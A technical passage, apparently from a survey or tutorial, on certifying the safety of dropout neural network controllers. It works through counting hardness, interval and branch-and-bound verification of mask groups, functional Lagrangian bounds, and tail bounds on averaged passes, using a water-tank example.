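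The proof starts from the problem of counting the ways to choose triples from a given list so that they cover each element of a set exactly once. We can write each triple as a number with one digit per element, so that with six elements the triple {1, 2, 3} becomes 111000 and {4, 5, 6} becomes 000111. If the number base is large enough to prevent carrying, the exact covers are the selections that add up to 111111. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, use this standard conversion, which preserves the number of solutions, and an earlier result that counting the covers is #P-complete. Counting the subsets with a given sum is therefore #P-complete too. Haase and Kiefer (2015), in *The Complexity of the Kth Largest Subset Problem and Related Problems*, note that the number of subsets that add up to exactly T is the number that add up to at most T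 minus the number that add up to at most T − 1, so two knapsack counts would give the number of subsets with a given sum.

A yes-or-no version of the problem is also hard. Haase and Kiefer study whether a sum of independent random delays stays below a limit with at least a given probability. They show that this question is complete for the complexity class PP, which contains NP and is probably much larger. A dropout neuron's contribution is such a delay, equal to 0 with probability p and to wᵢ otherwise. If every "yes" had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, a hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which most theorists think unlikely. So we shouldn't expect every true statement of the form "this neuron is safe with probability at least 0.99" to have such a proof.

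### Counting without a list

The hard instances need enormous numbers, with a digit for every element of the puzzle. When the contributions are small whole numbers, a table does the job. Let F(i, j) be the probability that the first i neurons contribute at most j in total. Neuron i is either off or on, so

F(i, j) = p · F(i − 1, j) + (1 − p) · F(i − 1, j − wᵢ)

starting from F(0, j) = 1 for j ≥ 0, with F = 0 whenever j is negative. This is the weighted form of a recurrence that Stefankovic, Vempala and Vigoda (2010), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions*, give for plain counting.

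At level 0.25, the tank's neurons contribute 0.25, 0.75 and 0.25, or 1, 3 and 1 in units of a quarter. A drain below 0.5 means a total of at most 1 unit. After the first neuron, F(1, 0) = 0.2 and F(1, 1) = 1. After the second, F(2, 0) = 0.04 and F(2, 1) = 0.2. The last step gives

F(3, 1) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.072

so a random mask drains enough with probability 0.928, as the list of masks also showed. For 256 neurons whose contributions are whole numbers from 0 to 255, the table has about 17 million entries, where a list would have 10⁷⁷ masks. A negative contribution fits the same table if we swap the meaning of its switch, which turns p into 1 − p for that neuron. If all contributions are equal, the calculation is easier still, because only the number of neurons kept matters.

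Real contributions are not whole numbers. Rounding them all down before filling in the table gives a sound upper bound on the chance of draining too little, but the bound may not be close. Stefankovic and colleagues point out that changing the capacity by an exponentially small fraction can change the number of solutions by a constant factor. In their table, each entry instead holds the smallest capacity that allows a given number of solutions. The numbers of solutions go up in small percentage steps, so the table stays small however large the weights are. Their algorithm estimates the true count within a relative error ε, in time proportional to n³/ε times a logarithm, where n is the number of neurons. For 100 neurons and an error of 1%, that is about 10⁸ operations times the logarithm, compared with 10³⁰ masks.

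Gopalan, Klivans and Meka (2010), in *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs*, independently found a different method, which merges partial sums that have nearly the same chance of ending within the capacity. It covers any independent switches, so it works for dropout rates other than 0.5. The fastest deterministic scheme so far, from Jin, Park and Saha (2026) in *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack*, takes time that grows roughly as n²·⁴/ε¹·⁴, but their theorem is for equally likely subsets.

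A relative error suits a safety case because even a failure probability of one in a billion is computed to within 1% of its value. The same methods also handle a command that is too *large*, since swapping on and off for every switch turns that case into another knapsack problem.

### Where these schemes stop

All of this applies to one linear neuron in one state. The contributions change with the state, so a result for a tank level of 0.25 proves nothing about 0.26. Running the scheme on a grid of states therefore gives (c) only at the grid points.

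Statement (b) requires a single mask to be safe in many states at once, and each state adds an inequality on the same switches. Gopalan and colleagues can count the solutions to k knapsack inequalities together, but the running time grows as (n/ε) to a power of order k², so their method is practical only for a few states. Its relative error applies to the number of safe masks, not unsafe ones, so if 99.9% of masks are safe, a 1% error in the count is about ten times the failure probability.

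A second hidden layer makes exact checking harder. Suppose the first layer consists of neurons that always output 1, like the third neuron of the tank, with dropout at 0.5. After rescaling, each one outputs a random 0 or 1, which can stand for a true-or-false variable. The next layer, which has no dropout, can then encode any logical formula built from clauses such as "a or b or not c". The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one of the three variables is 1 and 0 otherwise, and 1 − c stands for "not c". *Reluplex* uses the same construction with ordinary inputs. If the command is the number of satisfied clauses, and it is unsafe only when all clauses are satisfied, then the unsafe masks are exactly the solutions of the formula.

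Any method that estimates the failure probability with a guaranteed relative error must distinguish zero from a tiny positive probability. It would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem, so no fast method of this kind can exist for such networks unless P = NP. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, report the same barrier for measuring how much of a deterministic network's *input* space is unsafe. Sampling masks can still give an estimate with a fixed absolute error.

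Verification is still hard when the layers are narrow. The construction above uses one neuron per variable, but *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) packs all the variables into a single input between 0 and 1 and proves that verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks four neurons wide.

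## Grouping masks with interval bounds

Checking masks one at a time repeats work, because many masks pass or fail for the same reason. The tank controller's third neuron adds at most 0.25 to the drain, and it never changes whether a mask meets the requirement "u is at least 0.5". One check could therefore cover both mask 1, 1, 1 and mask 1, 1, 0.

A verifier can make such a check by fixing some neurons' switches and leaving the others *free*, so that each may be on or off. The masks that fit this description form a mask group. A star marks a free switch, so (1, 1, ∗) stands for the two masks above. If a group has k₀ switches fixed off and k₁ fixed on, its probability is

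pᵏ⁰ · (1 − p)ᵏ¹

A group's probability depends only on its fixed switches, because each free switch's probabilities of being on and off add up to 1. For example, in a network with 512 dropout neurons and a dropout rate of 10%, the group that keeps ten particular neurons contains 2⁵⁰² masks and has probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

### The interval for a free switch

Interval bound propagation pushes a lower and an upper limit through the network, layer by layer. Suppose neuron i outputs something between lᵢ and uᵢ over all states in X. After dropout, the next layer receives zᵢhᵢ/(1 − p), whose range depends on the switch:

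- fixed on: from lᵢ/(1 − p) to uᵢ/(1 − p)
- fixed off: exactly 0
- free: from min(0, lᵢ)/(1 − p) to max(0, uᵢ)/(1 − p)

The range for a free switch is the *hull* of the other two ranges, the smallest interval that contains both. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so its hull runs from 0 to uᵢ/(1 − p).

A neuron in the next layer adds up its weighted inputs and a bias. This sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at the lower end of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the upper end, and largest when the ends are swapped. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both limits gives the range of the neuron's output. Repeating this up to the last layer gives an interval for the command and takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

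That interval is sound for every state in X and every mask in the group. Each neuron in the first layer outputs a value inside its range, and after dropout the value is inside the new range because the hull contains both 0 and the scaled output. A sum of such values lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends, so the same argument applies to each later layer and finally to the command. If the command's interval lies inside the safe set S, every mask in the group is safe on all of X. Otherwise, some mask may be unsafe, or the bound may just be loose.

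### Splitting groups until the gap closes

When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier can split the group and try again on the halves, a pattern that computer scientists call *branch and bound*. As before, A is the probability proved safe and B the probability proved unsafe. For statement (b), the algorithm is:

1. Start with a single group in which every switch is free. Its probability is 1. Set A and B to 0.
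2. Take an undecided group and bound the command over all of X. If the interval lies inside S, add the group's probability to A.
3. Otherwise, bound the command for the same group at a few single states. If the interval at one of them lies entirely outside S, every mask in the group fails there, so add the group's probability to B.
4. If neither test succeeds, choose a free switch and replace the group with two smaller ones, one with the switch on and one with it off.
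5. Repeat from step 2 until 1 − A − B is small enough.

The groups never overlap, so their probabilities can be added, and the true value lies between A and 1 − B at every stage. A designer who needs a probability of 1 − δ can stop as soon as A reaches 1 − δ, or give up as soon as B exceeds δ. In the worst case the algorithm fixes every switch and checks each mask separately, which takes roughly twice as many bound calculations as checking them one by one from the start. A group with no free switches is an ordinary network, so a complete verifier can decide whether it is safe if the interval bounds can't.

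For statement (c), divide X into pieces, run the algorithm separately on each and take the smallest A.

This algorithm directly adapts published methods to masks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses the same bookkeeping for a fixed network with a random input. Wicker and colleagues bound whole sets of networks at once for Gaussian weights. Neither group tested its method on dropout masks.

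### The tank in four groups

Listing the tank's masks gave a probability of exactly 0.64 that the drain is at least 0.5 at every level. With all three switches free, the neurons contribute 0 to 1, 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.25, so the interval for the drain runs from 0 to 2.25, which is too wide to show whether the drain is at least 0.5. Fixing z₁ = z₂ = 1 doesn't change this interval. The real drain in the group (1, 1, ∗) is x + (1 − x) plus between 0 and 0.25, so it never falls below 1. But interval bound propagation keeps only a range for each neuron, which is 0 to 1 for both x and 1 − x. Its lower bound of 0 adds the minimum of x, which occurs when the tank is empty, to the minimum of 1 − x, which occurs when it is full.

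One remedy is to split the level at 0.5. In the lower half, 1 − x is at least 0.5, and in the upper half x is at least 0.5. Either way the drain is at least 0.5, which is just enough for a proof.

The other remedy is to use *linear bounds*, which describe each neuron's limits by formulas in x instead of by plain numbers. The first neuron then contributes exactly x, the second exactly 1 − x, and the free third neuron between 0 and 0.25. The lower limits add up to x + (1 − x) + 0 = 1, because the x cancels. (Linear bounds are exact here because no neuron's input changes sign between level 0 and level 1. When an input does change sign, a line can only approximate the ReLU, so linear bounds can be loose too.)

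With either remedy, four groups settle the question:

| Group | Probability | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, ∗) | 0.64 | drain at least 0.5 on both halves of the tank | safe |
| (1, 0, ∗) | 0.16 | drain at most 0.25 when the tank is empty | unsafe |
| (0, 1, ∗) | 0.16 | drain at most 0.25 when the tank is full | unsafe |
| (0, 0, ∗) | 0.04 | drain at most 0.25 at every level | unsafe |

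So A = 0.64 and B = 0.36, which leaves no gap, and the algorithm reaches these values without splitting z₃. Three groups are enough, because at a full tank the second neuron outputs 1 − x = 0. Every mask in (0, ∗, ∗) therefore drains at most 0.25 at a full tank, and z₂ needs splitting only when z₁ is on.

Computing the value for (c) takes even less work. In the lower half of the tank, plain intervals prove the group (∗, 1, ∗) safe, and in the upper half they prove (1, ∗, ∗) safe. Each group has probability 0.8, which is the exact value for (c).

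For the overflow requirement, a single split on z₁ is enough. If z₁ is on, the drain is at least x, so linear bounds show that the next level is at most 0.5. If z₁ is off, a full tank drains at most 0.25 and overflows. These two groups give the same probability of 0.8 that previously required eight separate checks.

### Where the looseness comes from

The tank has only one hidden layer, which hides two problems.

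When a neuron drops out, all its outgoing weights become zero together, but interval bound propagation treats each of them separately. Suppose a neuron's contribution h is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. One neuron in the next layer outputs h, another outputs 1 − h, and the command is their sum, so every mask gives a command of exactly 1. If the mask is not fixed, however, both outputs range from 0 to 1, and the bound on the command runs from 0 to 2. Reaching 2 would require h to be 1 for one neuron and 0 for the other, which is impossible under any single mask.

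Linear bounds fix this example if they keep the switch as a variable, for instance by treating masks as extra inputs to the network. But the hull also contains the values between on and off. If the two neurons output max(0, h − 0.5) and max(0, 0.5 − h), their sum is 0.5 for both settings of the switch but 0 at the halfway point, so even the tightest bound over the hull has a lower limit of 0. Raising that limit requires splitting the switch, so that the on and off cases are bounded separately.

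The other problem is that free switches in successive layers compound. Take a dropout rate of 0.2 and a single state, in which every neuron in the first hidden layer outputs 1. In later layers, let each neuron's positive incoming weights add up to 2 and its negative ones to −1, with no bias. In the mean network, every neuron outputs 1. With all switches free, the ranges are:

- second layer: 0 to 2.5
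- third layer: 0 to 6.25
- fourth layer: 0 to 15.6

Each layer multiplies the upper bound by 2 for the weights and by 1.25 for the rescaling. A single neuron in the second layer can reach 2.5 if the mask keeps its positively weighted inputs and drops the others. A neuron in the third layer can reach 6.25 only if the same mask does this for many second-layer neurons, which usually have different weights.

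### What to split next

When a group is inconclusive, we can split either a switch or the set of states X. To choose, we can bound the group at a few single states. If it passes at each of them but fails on X as a whole, the range of states is the likely cause, so X should be split. The tank's group (1, 1, ∗) is an example. If the interval straddles the limit at a single state, splitting X won't help there, so a switch has to be split. In the tank's group (1, ∗, ∗), for example, the drain at level 0 ranges from 0 to 1.25. With only one dropout layer, just before the command, both ends of that range come from real masks, so the group contains both safe and unsafe masks. In deeper networks the test is only a guide.

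Splitting X inside a group doesn't split the group's probability. For (b), the group counts as safe only if it passes on every piece of X, and then it contributes its whole probability once.

It makes sense to take the most probable undecided group first, because deciding it narrows the gap the most. Boetius and colleagues use this rule for random inputs.

Switches in the last hidden layer can be scored simply, by the largest contribution each neuron can make to the command. On the tank the scores are 1, 1 and 0.25, which correctly leaves z₃ for last. In deeper networks a neuron's effect on the command is harder to judge. Boetius and colleagues try every possible cut with fast interval bounds, then make the one that appears to give the most improvement. For masks, this would take two fast calculations per free switch. On the tank the method fails at first because plain intervals over all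 levels give the drain a lower limit of 0 whichever switch is fixed, so all three switches get the same score. Splitting the range of levels first, or scoring at single states, breaks the tie.

Fixing the switches of early layers first may also help, because loose bounds there loosen the bounds in every later layer. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) reports a similar benefit on one network when splitting on whether a neuron's input is negative, for networks with random inputs. On a fully connected network with six hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, splitting layer by layer in order verified 93% of the test problems, while a score-based rule verified 57%. On a convolutional image network with 32 channels per layer, the score-based rule did better, verifying 83% compared with 53%. Each problem had a time limit of 120 seconds, so the percentages also depend on speed.

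### Branch and bound for random inputs

Published results on random inputs give some idea of how well branch and bound can work. Boetius and colleagues divide the input space into boxes and bound the network's output on each box with CROWN, a widely used method for computing linear bounds. They tested this on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. For one network, they bounded the share of inputs that violate a safety property. After ten seconds the bounds were 0.17% and 2.92%, which would be enough for a designer who only has to show that the share is below 3%. After an hour they were 1.12% and 1.75%. Another tool took almost nine hours to compute the exact value, 1.43%.

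They also compared branch and bound with listing every input combination, on networks that predict income from census data. All the inputs were discrete, as dropout switches are. Listing was faster with up to three input variables. Branch and bound was faster with four, which allow 38,000 combinations, and it solved the problem with seven in under half an hour. With eight variables and 2.4 billion combinations, about as many as there are masks for 31 neurons, it exceeded the one-hour time limit. The comparison with dropout masks is rough, because one cut on an ordered variable such as age can separate many values at once, while 31 switches make 31 dimensions with only two values each.

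If masks are treated as extra inputs, this algorithm applies almost directly to (c) at a single state. It accepts whole-number variables and any distribution with a formula for the probability of a box, so it would split each dropout switch into the cases 0 and 1 and multiply the probabilities. It does not cover (b), because it averages over all inputs, while (b) would need each bound to be computed over the whole range of states.

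Li, Chen and colleagues (*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, 2026) choose their boxes by sampling. They run the network on random inputs, keep mostly the points near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, and fit a regression tree to them. The tree's leaves are boxes that roughly follow the boundary, and CROWN checks each one. On nine of the collision-avoidance networks, with Gaussian inputs, the method left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided. A basic branch and bound that always halves the longest side ran past the two-hour limit on all nine. That baseline lacks the trial cuts that worked best for Boetius and colleagues, so the comparison is little evidence of how Boetius and colleagues' full method would perform. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, Li and colleagues' method left between 8% and 65%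 undecided.

The sampling idea should carry over to masks, although Li and colleagues don't try it. We could sample masks, test each subnetwork at several states, and fit a tree that predicts the verdict from the switches. Each leaf would be a group of masks to verify. On the tank, the tree would split on z₁ and z₂ but never on z₃.

Wang and Tsiotras split on neurons instead of inputs, so that in each branch the split neuron is either off or linear. This helps a lot when there are many inputs. On images of handwritten digits with six layers of 256 neurons, their method solved every problem, while the tool from Boetius and colleagues solved 23%. On the collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs, their method solved 48% and the tool solved 92%. Their approach looks attractive for a dropout controller, which has many switches, but it makes the probabilities harder to compute.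 Each branch requires weighted sums of switches to stay above or below some limit, instead of fixing particular switches, and finding the probability of even one such requirement is the knapsack counting problem. Wang and Tsiotras face a similar difficulty with Gaussian inputs in high dimensions. They estimate the probabilities by sampling, so their results hold with a confidence level, which is above 99.99% in nearly all cases.

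Their method assumes that the output depends only on the input, so dropout has to be off and the result describes the mean network, even for the benchmark network that has dropout layers.

Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, cut the input space into regions on which a ReLU network is linear and integrate over them to bound the whole distribution of the output. Their method requires the input to have a continuous density, so the input cannot include switches that are either 0 or 1.

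### Weight boxes

The methods for Bayesian neural networks are closer to dropout than those for random inputs. The 2020 method of Wicker and colleagues draws a set of weights from the distribution, builds a box around it by giving every weight a small range, and checks that all networks in the box are safe on all of X. If the safe boxes don't overlap, their total probability is a lower bound for (b). Since a weight and the value it multiplies both have a range, the smallest and largest products are each at one of the four combinations of their limits. In a mask group the weights are known numbers, so the sign of each weight determines which limit of the value gives the smallest product and which gives the largest.

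Wicker and colleagues mention dropout as a possible extension and suggest computing the probability of the safe weights by Monte Carlo sampling. Mask groups need no sampling, because a group's probability is a product of known factors. The product must run over neurons, whereas their formula for independent Gaussian weights multiplies over weights. Dropout keeps or drops all of a neuron's outgoing weights together, so if a neuron with ten outgoing weights survives with probability 0.8, treating those weights as independent would wrongly give 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

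*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) adds an upper bound, so the true probability lies between two certified limits, as it does with A and 1 − B. Their method checks properties of collision-avoidance networks with about 5,000 parameters in under a second. For a network with 471,000 parameters that classifies traffic signs, they got useful bounds only by training the network to resist small changes to the image.

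The certified probability depends heavily on the size of the boxes. Batten and colleagues start with a small box and widen it step by step for as long as linear bounds prove it safe. A refined version uses the network's gradient to widen the box further in directions that should keep it safe. They corrected an error in the 2020 code, then compared the methods using the same number of bound calculations for each. For a digit classifier with one layer of 128 neurons, the average certified probability rose from 26% with fixed boxes to 57% with growing boxes and 58% with growing boxes that also used the gradient. With two layers of 1,024 neurons, all three methods certified 0%.

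The same idea works for masks, although Batten and colleagues tested only Gaussian weights. The method starts from one safe mask and frees its switches one by one while the bound still holds. In the tank example, starting from (1, 1, 1) with linear bounds, it can free z₃ but not z₁ or z₂. It takes four bound calculations to find the group (1, 1, ∗), which has probability 0.64. This could be quicker than splitting from the top when a few large groups hold most of the probability. However, groups grown from different masks can overlap, and then their probabilities can't be added directly. The method also never shows that a mask is unsafe, so it gives no upper bound on the probability of safety.

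The percentages for Gaussian weights are probably optimistic for dropout. In most of the networks that Batten and colleagues tested, the standard deviation of a weight was about 0.00001, and in two it was about 0.001. A free switch moves a weight from its full value to zero, so the intervals are much wider and more switches have to be fixed.

Every fixed switch makes the group less probable. Batten and colleagues point out the same effect for 1,000 weights, where a single box that extends three standard deviations either side of each mean has a probability of less than 8%. Suppose a controller has 512 dropout neurons and a dropout rate of 10%, and a proof has to fix the same 100 switches in every group. The most probable group then has a probability of 0.003%, and covering half of the total probability takes nearly 10¹³ groups. Grouping can therefore verify a wide controller only if a small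 number of neurons determine whether the command is safe.

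## Bounding the average action and its tail without listing masks

A controller that acts on the average of many passes can be safe even if many of its masks are unsafe, and we can bound that average without sorting the masks into safe and unsafe ones. This helps with wide controllers, where too many neurons affect the command for grouping masks to work.

Berrada and colleagues call their method the *functional Lagrangian*. In optimisation, a Lagrange multiplier replaces a constraint with a penalty. Here the constraint is that each layer's output must equal the next layer's input, and the penalty is a function instead of a single number.

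### One multiplier function per layer

In a two-layer controller, the first layer maps the state x to a vector v, and the second maps v to the command u. The layers draw their masks independently. We want an upper bound on the average score E[g(u)] that holds for every x in X. Setting g(u) = u bounds the average command from above, and g(u) = −u bounds it from below.

Pick any two functions λ₁(v) and λ₂(u), the multipliers. Then for every x in X

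E[g(u)] ≤ max over x of E[λ₁(v)] + max over v of (E[λ₂(u) | v] − λ₁(v)) + max over u of (g(u) − λ₂(u))

where E[λ₂(u) | v] averages over the second layer's masks while v stays fixed. The maxima over v and u run over ranges that contain every value these numbers can take under any mask. Interval bounds supply such ranges.

The bound holds because replacing each maximum with an average over the values that actually occur makes the multipliers cancel, leaving only E[g(u)]. An average never exceeds the maximum, so the original expression is at least E[g(u)]. This is true for any λ₁ and λ₂, so every choice gives a sound bound, though a bad choice gives a loose one. Each additional network layer adds one more middle term.

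The bound is exact if λ₂ = g and λ₁(v) = E[g(u) | v], because the second and third terms vanish and the first is the largest average score itself. But this λ₁ is the expected score of the rest of the network as a function of v, and maximising its average over x is as hard as the original problem. Berrada and colleagues instead choose a simple family of functions, such as linear ones, and adjust the coefficients by gradient descent to lower the bound. They can solve the inner maximisations roughly during the descent, because only the last evaluation has to be a true upper bound.

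For the tank, v is the list (x, 1 − x, 1). To bound the average drain from below, we take g(u) = λ₂(u) = −u and λ₁(v) = −(0.8v₁ + 0.8v₂ + 0.2v₃). The second and third terms are then zero, and the first is −1 at every level, so the average drain is at least 1. Plain intervals gave a lower limit of 0 for the same controller.

### Linear multipliers use only the mean weights

Suppose λ₂(u) = θ·u for some coefficient θ. A masked layer computes u = W·ReLU(v) + b, where the masks make the weights W random. The average of θ·u is θ·(E[W]·ReLU(v) + b), so the masks affect it only through the mean weights E[W]. With the usual rescaling by 1/(1 − p), these are the trained weights of the mean network.

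Berrada and colleagues show that, on an ordinary network, linear multipliers give the same bound as the earlier method from *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018). We can therefore run that method on the mean network, as long as the ranges for v and u still cover every mask.

The ranges must cover every mask for the bound to be guaranteed. The second-layer ReLU neuron described earlier outputs 0 in the mean network but 0.2 on average over masks. Its input is either −1 or 0.25 and averages 0. On the range from −1 to 0.25, the line 0.2 + 0.2y never falls below ReLU(y), and its average is 0.2, exactly the neuron's average output. If we had used the mean network's own range, which is the single point 0, the same calculation would have given a false upper bound of 0.

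Bounds from linear multipliers can also be loose, because they don't account for how probability is distributed across the input's range. Suppose ten dropout neurons feed the same ReLU neuron, each contributing 0.125 when it is on. The input still runs from −1 to 0.25 and averages 0, so the bound is still 0.2. But the input now reaches −1 only if all ten neurons drop out, and the true average output is 0.060. A quadratic multiplier can use the input's variance, 0.025, to tighten the bound to 0.079.

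### Two corrections for curved multipliers

The appendix to Berrada and colleagues' paper gives formulas for quadratic and exponential multipliers, including a version for dropout, but the formulas need two corrections.

If a neuron's output is h and its outgoing weight is w, its masked contribution has variance w²h²·p(1 − p). The printed dropout formula has w·h·p(1 − p), without the squares, so a negative weight would give a negative variance. For the ten neurons above, it makes the variance eight times too large. For contributions above 1, it makes the variance too small. (The paper also describes its p as the probability of dropout, but the formulas use it as the probability of keeping a weight.)

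The appendix also assumes that each weight drops out independently, which is wrong for neuron dropout, where all of a neuron's outgoing weights drop out together. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and sends inputs y₁ and y₂ to two neurons through weights of 1. The average of exp(y₁ + y₂) is 0.8e² + 0.2 = 6.11, but treating the weights as independent gives (0.8e + 0.2)² = 5.64. An upper bound based on the smaller number could be too low.

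Neither problem affects the paper's dropout results, which use linear multipliers and so depend only on mean weights. Its one experiment with an exponential multiplier used a deterministic image classifier with random input noise. The exponential multiplier raised the guaranteed score, which the next part explains, from 5.6% with linear multipliers to 23.2%. This suggests that curved multipliers could also help on dropout networks, once the formulas are corrected.

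### Guarantees for detecting unfamiliar images

The dropout experiments test whether a classifier stays unsure about kinds of images it never saw in training. LeNet, a small convolutional network, was trained to classify handwritten digits, and the unfamiliar images were handwritten letters. Three larger VGG-style networks were trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and the unfamiliar images came from the different classes of CIFAR-100. Each network has one dropout layer near the output, with a rate of 0.5 in LeNet and 0.2 in the VGG networks.

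The detector calls an image unfamiliar if its confidence, the network's highest average class probability, is below a threshold. Its score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets lower confidence than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector 100%. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) defines the worst-case AUC as the lowest score possible when an attacker may change every pixel of each unfamiliar image by up to ε to raise the confidence. A verifier that proves an upper bound on that confidence gives a *guaranteed* AUC, which is a lower bound on the worst-case AUC. An attack that searches for such changes gives an upper bound, because the worst-case AUC can't be higher than the AUC under the changes it finds.

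| Network | ε | Guaranteed AUC, bound propagation | Guaranteed AUC, functional Lagrangian | Ceiling from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.01 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| LeNet | 0.03 | 0.0% | 14.1% | 57.6% |
| LeNet | 0.05 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 44.0% |
| VGG-16 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 25.6% | 60.9% |
| VGG-32 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 25.8% | 64.7% |
| VGG-64 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, ε = 0.05 is about 13 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The 0.001 used for the VGG networks is a quarter of one level.

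Bound propagation has to allow for the worst mask, so its bound on the confidence was useless in every case. The functional Lagrangian starts from the same bounds but averages over the masks, which is enough to give a useful guarantee. On LeNet it adds about 50 seconds per image, roughly doubling the time bound propagation takes. On the largest VGG network the relative increase is small.

Still, every guaranteed figure is below 50%, so none rules out a detector that does worse than guessing. Every figure is also more than 30 percentage points below the ceiling. Much better guarantees are possible if training aims for them. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports almost perfect guaranteed AUCs on some image sets, though for networks without dropout. Verifying a controller also requires statement (d) to hold for every state in X, whereas an AUC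 averages over a sample of images, here 500 with a small neighbourhood around each.

### Bounding the tail

A bound on the average command does not directly limit how often the command strays far from that average. Later work on random networks often seeks such a limit. For example, *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) seeks to prove that a network's worst-case error stays below a threshold with high probability.

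For a command that is a sum of independently masked terms, an exponential function does the job. Take the tank and the requirement "u is at least 0.5". For any t > 0, the quantity exp(t(0.5 − u)) is above 1 whenever the drain is too small, and positive otherwise. So its average is at least the probability of draining too little:

P(u < 0.5) ≤ E[exp(t(0.5 − u))]

The exponential of a sum is a product, and the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. If neuron i contributes aᵢ when it is on, then

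E[exp(−t·u)] = (p + (1 − p)·exp(−t·a₁)) × … × (p + (1 − p)·exp(−t·aₘ))

As a function of t, this average is the *moment generating function* of the command, and the resulting limit is a Chernoff bound. Computing the average for a layer of 256 neurons takes only 256 factors.

At a full tank the contributions are 1, 0 and 0.25. The best t is about 2.1 and gives a bound of 0.57, far above the exact probability of 0.2. A straight line gives a tighter bound of 0.33. The drain u at a full tank lies between 0 and 1.25 and averages 1. Over that range the line (1.25 − u)/0.75 is never negative, and it is at least 1 when u is below 0.5, so its average of 0.33 bounds the probability. In the functional Lagrangian, g is 1 for an unsafe command and 0 for a safe one, and the exponential and the line are two choices of multiplier.

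The exponential bound does extend easily to every level. At t = 2.1, the factors for the first two neurons multiply to

0.04 + 0.64·exp(−t) + 0.16·(exp(−t·x) + exp(−t·(1 − x)))

which is largest at x = 0 and x = 1, so 0.57 holds for the whole tank. For a larger network with one dropout layer before the command, we could use the worst end of each neuron's range separately, which is sound but loses the link between x and 1 − x. On the tank, two pieces then give 0.92 and ten pieces give 0.62.

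### What averaging buys

The exponential bound becomes useful when the controller averages several passes. Ten passes draw ten independent masks, so the expectation of the product is again the product of the expectations, and the bound for ten passes is the single-pass bound to the tenth power, 0.57¹⁰ or about 0.004. The exact probability that the ten-pass average drains less than 0.5 at a full tank is about 0.00034. The straight-line bound is still 0.33, because averaging changes neither the mean nor the range.

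The exact probability is small because the first neuron must be missing from at least six of the ten passes, when we expect it to be missing from two. A designer who wants a failure probability below one in a thousand needs nine passes by the exact calculation and 13 by the bound, so using the loose bound adds four passes.

Averaging helps only if the mean command is safe. If the requirement were "u is at least 1.1", a single pass at a full tank would fail 36% of the time, but the average of very many passes would almost always fail, because the mean drain is 1.

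With dropout in several layers, the command is no longer a sum of independent terms, and its moment generating function doesn't factor. The passes are still independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, and it needs only the mean m of one pass and the width R of its range. The probability that the average of T passes falls below m − a is at most exp(−2Ta²/R²). Linear multipliers can give a lower limit on m, and interval bounds can give an upper limit on R. Both limits hold on all of X, so together they could certify statement (c) for a deep controller that averages. On the tank, m = 1, a = 0.5 and R = 1.25, and the bound for ten passes is 0.04, ten times the earlier bound. In deep networks R can be very large, and a range ten times as wide needs a hundred times as many passes for the same bound.

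### What averaging costs

Ten dropout passes take ten times the arithmetic of one. *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing* (2025) also measured 11.5 times the memory when it ran ten in parallel on an image classifier. The time available per step usually limits how many passes a controller can run. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) steered a model car by the average of its dropout passes. It used 64 passes in simulation but 16 on the real car, which let the car process about 20 images a second with limited graphics memory.

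The variance estimated from a few passes is also an unreliable warning signal. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (Pim and Pryer, 2026) gives a formula for the error in this estimate, which depends on the variance and on the fourth power of the deviations. At a full tank, the drain has variance 0.17. With ten passes, the standard error of the estimated variance is about half the variance, and reducing it to 10% takes about 220 passes. A controller can therefore average enough passes to steer safely but too few to estimate its uncertainty well.

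One way to reduce computation is to estimate the mean and variance in a single pass by approximating how each layer changes them. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) reports results close to those of 10,000 random passes. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) found that, on a house-price data set, random sampling estimated the mean more accurately than its approximation after a little over 100 passes, but still estimated the spread less accurately after 500. These methods are suitable for triggering warnings but not for certifying a controller, because their error has no proven bound.

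### How much redundancy reliable outputs need

Instead of averaging ten passes, a designer could build a network so redundant that a single pass is reliable. Manita, Peletier and colleagues (2022) prove in *Universal Approximation in Dropout Neural Networks* that for any function an ordinary network can approximate, some dropout network approximates it with high probability while its masks stay on. They first combine masked copies of the ordinary network so that the average over masks exactly matches its output, then put many independent copies of the result side by side to reduce the variation.

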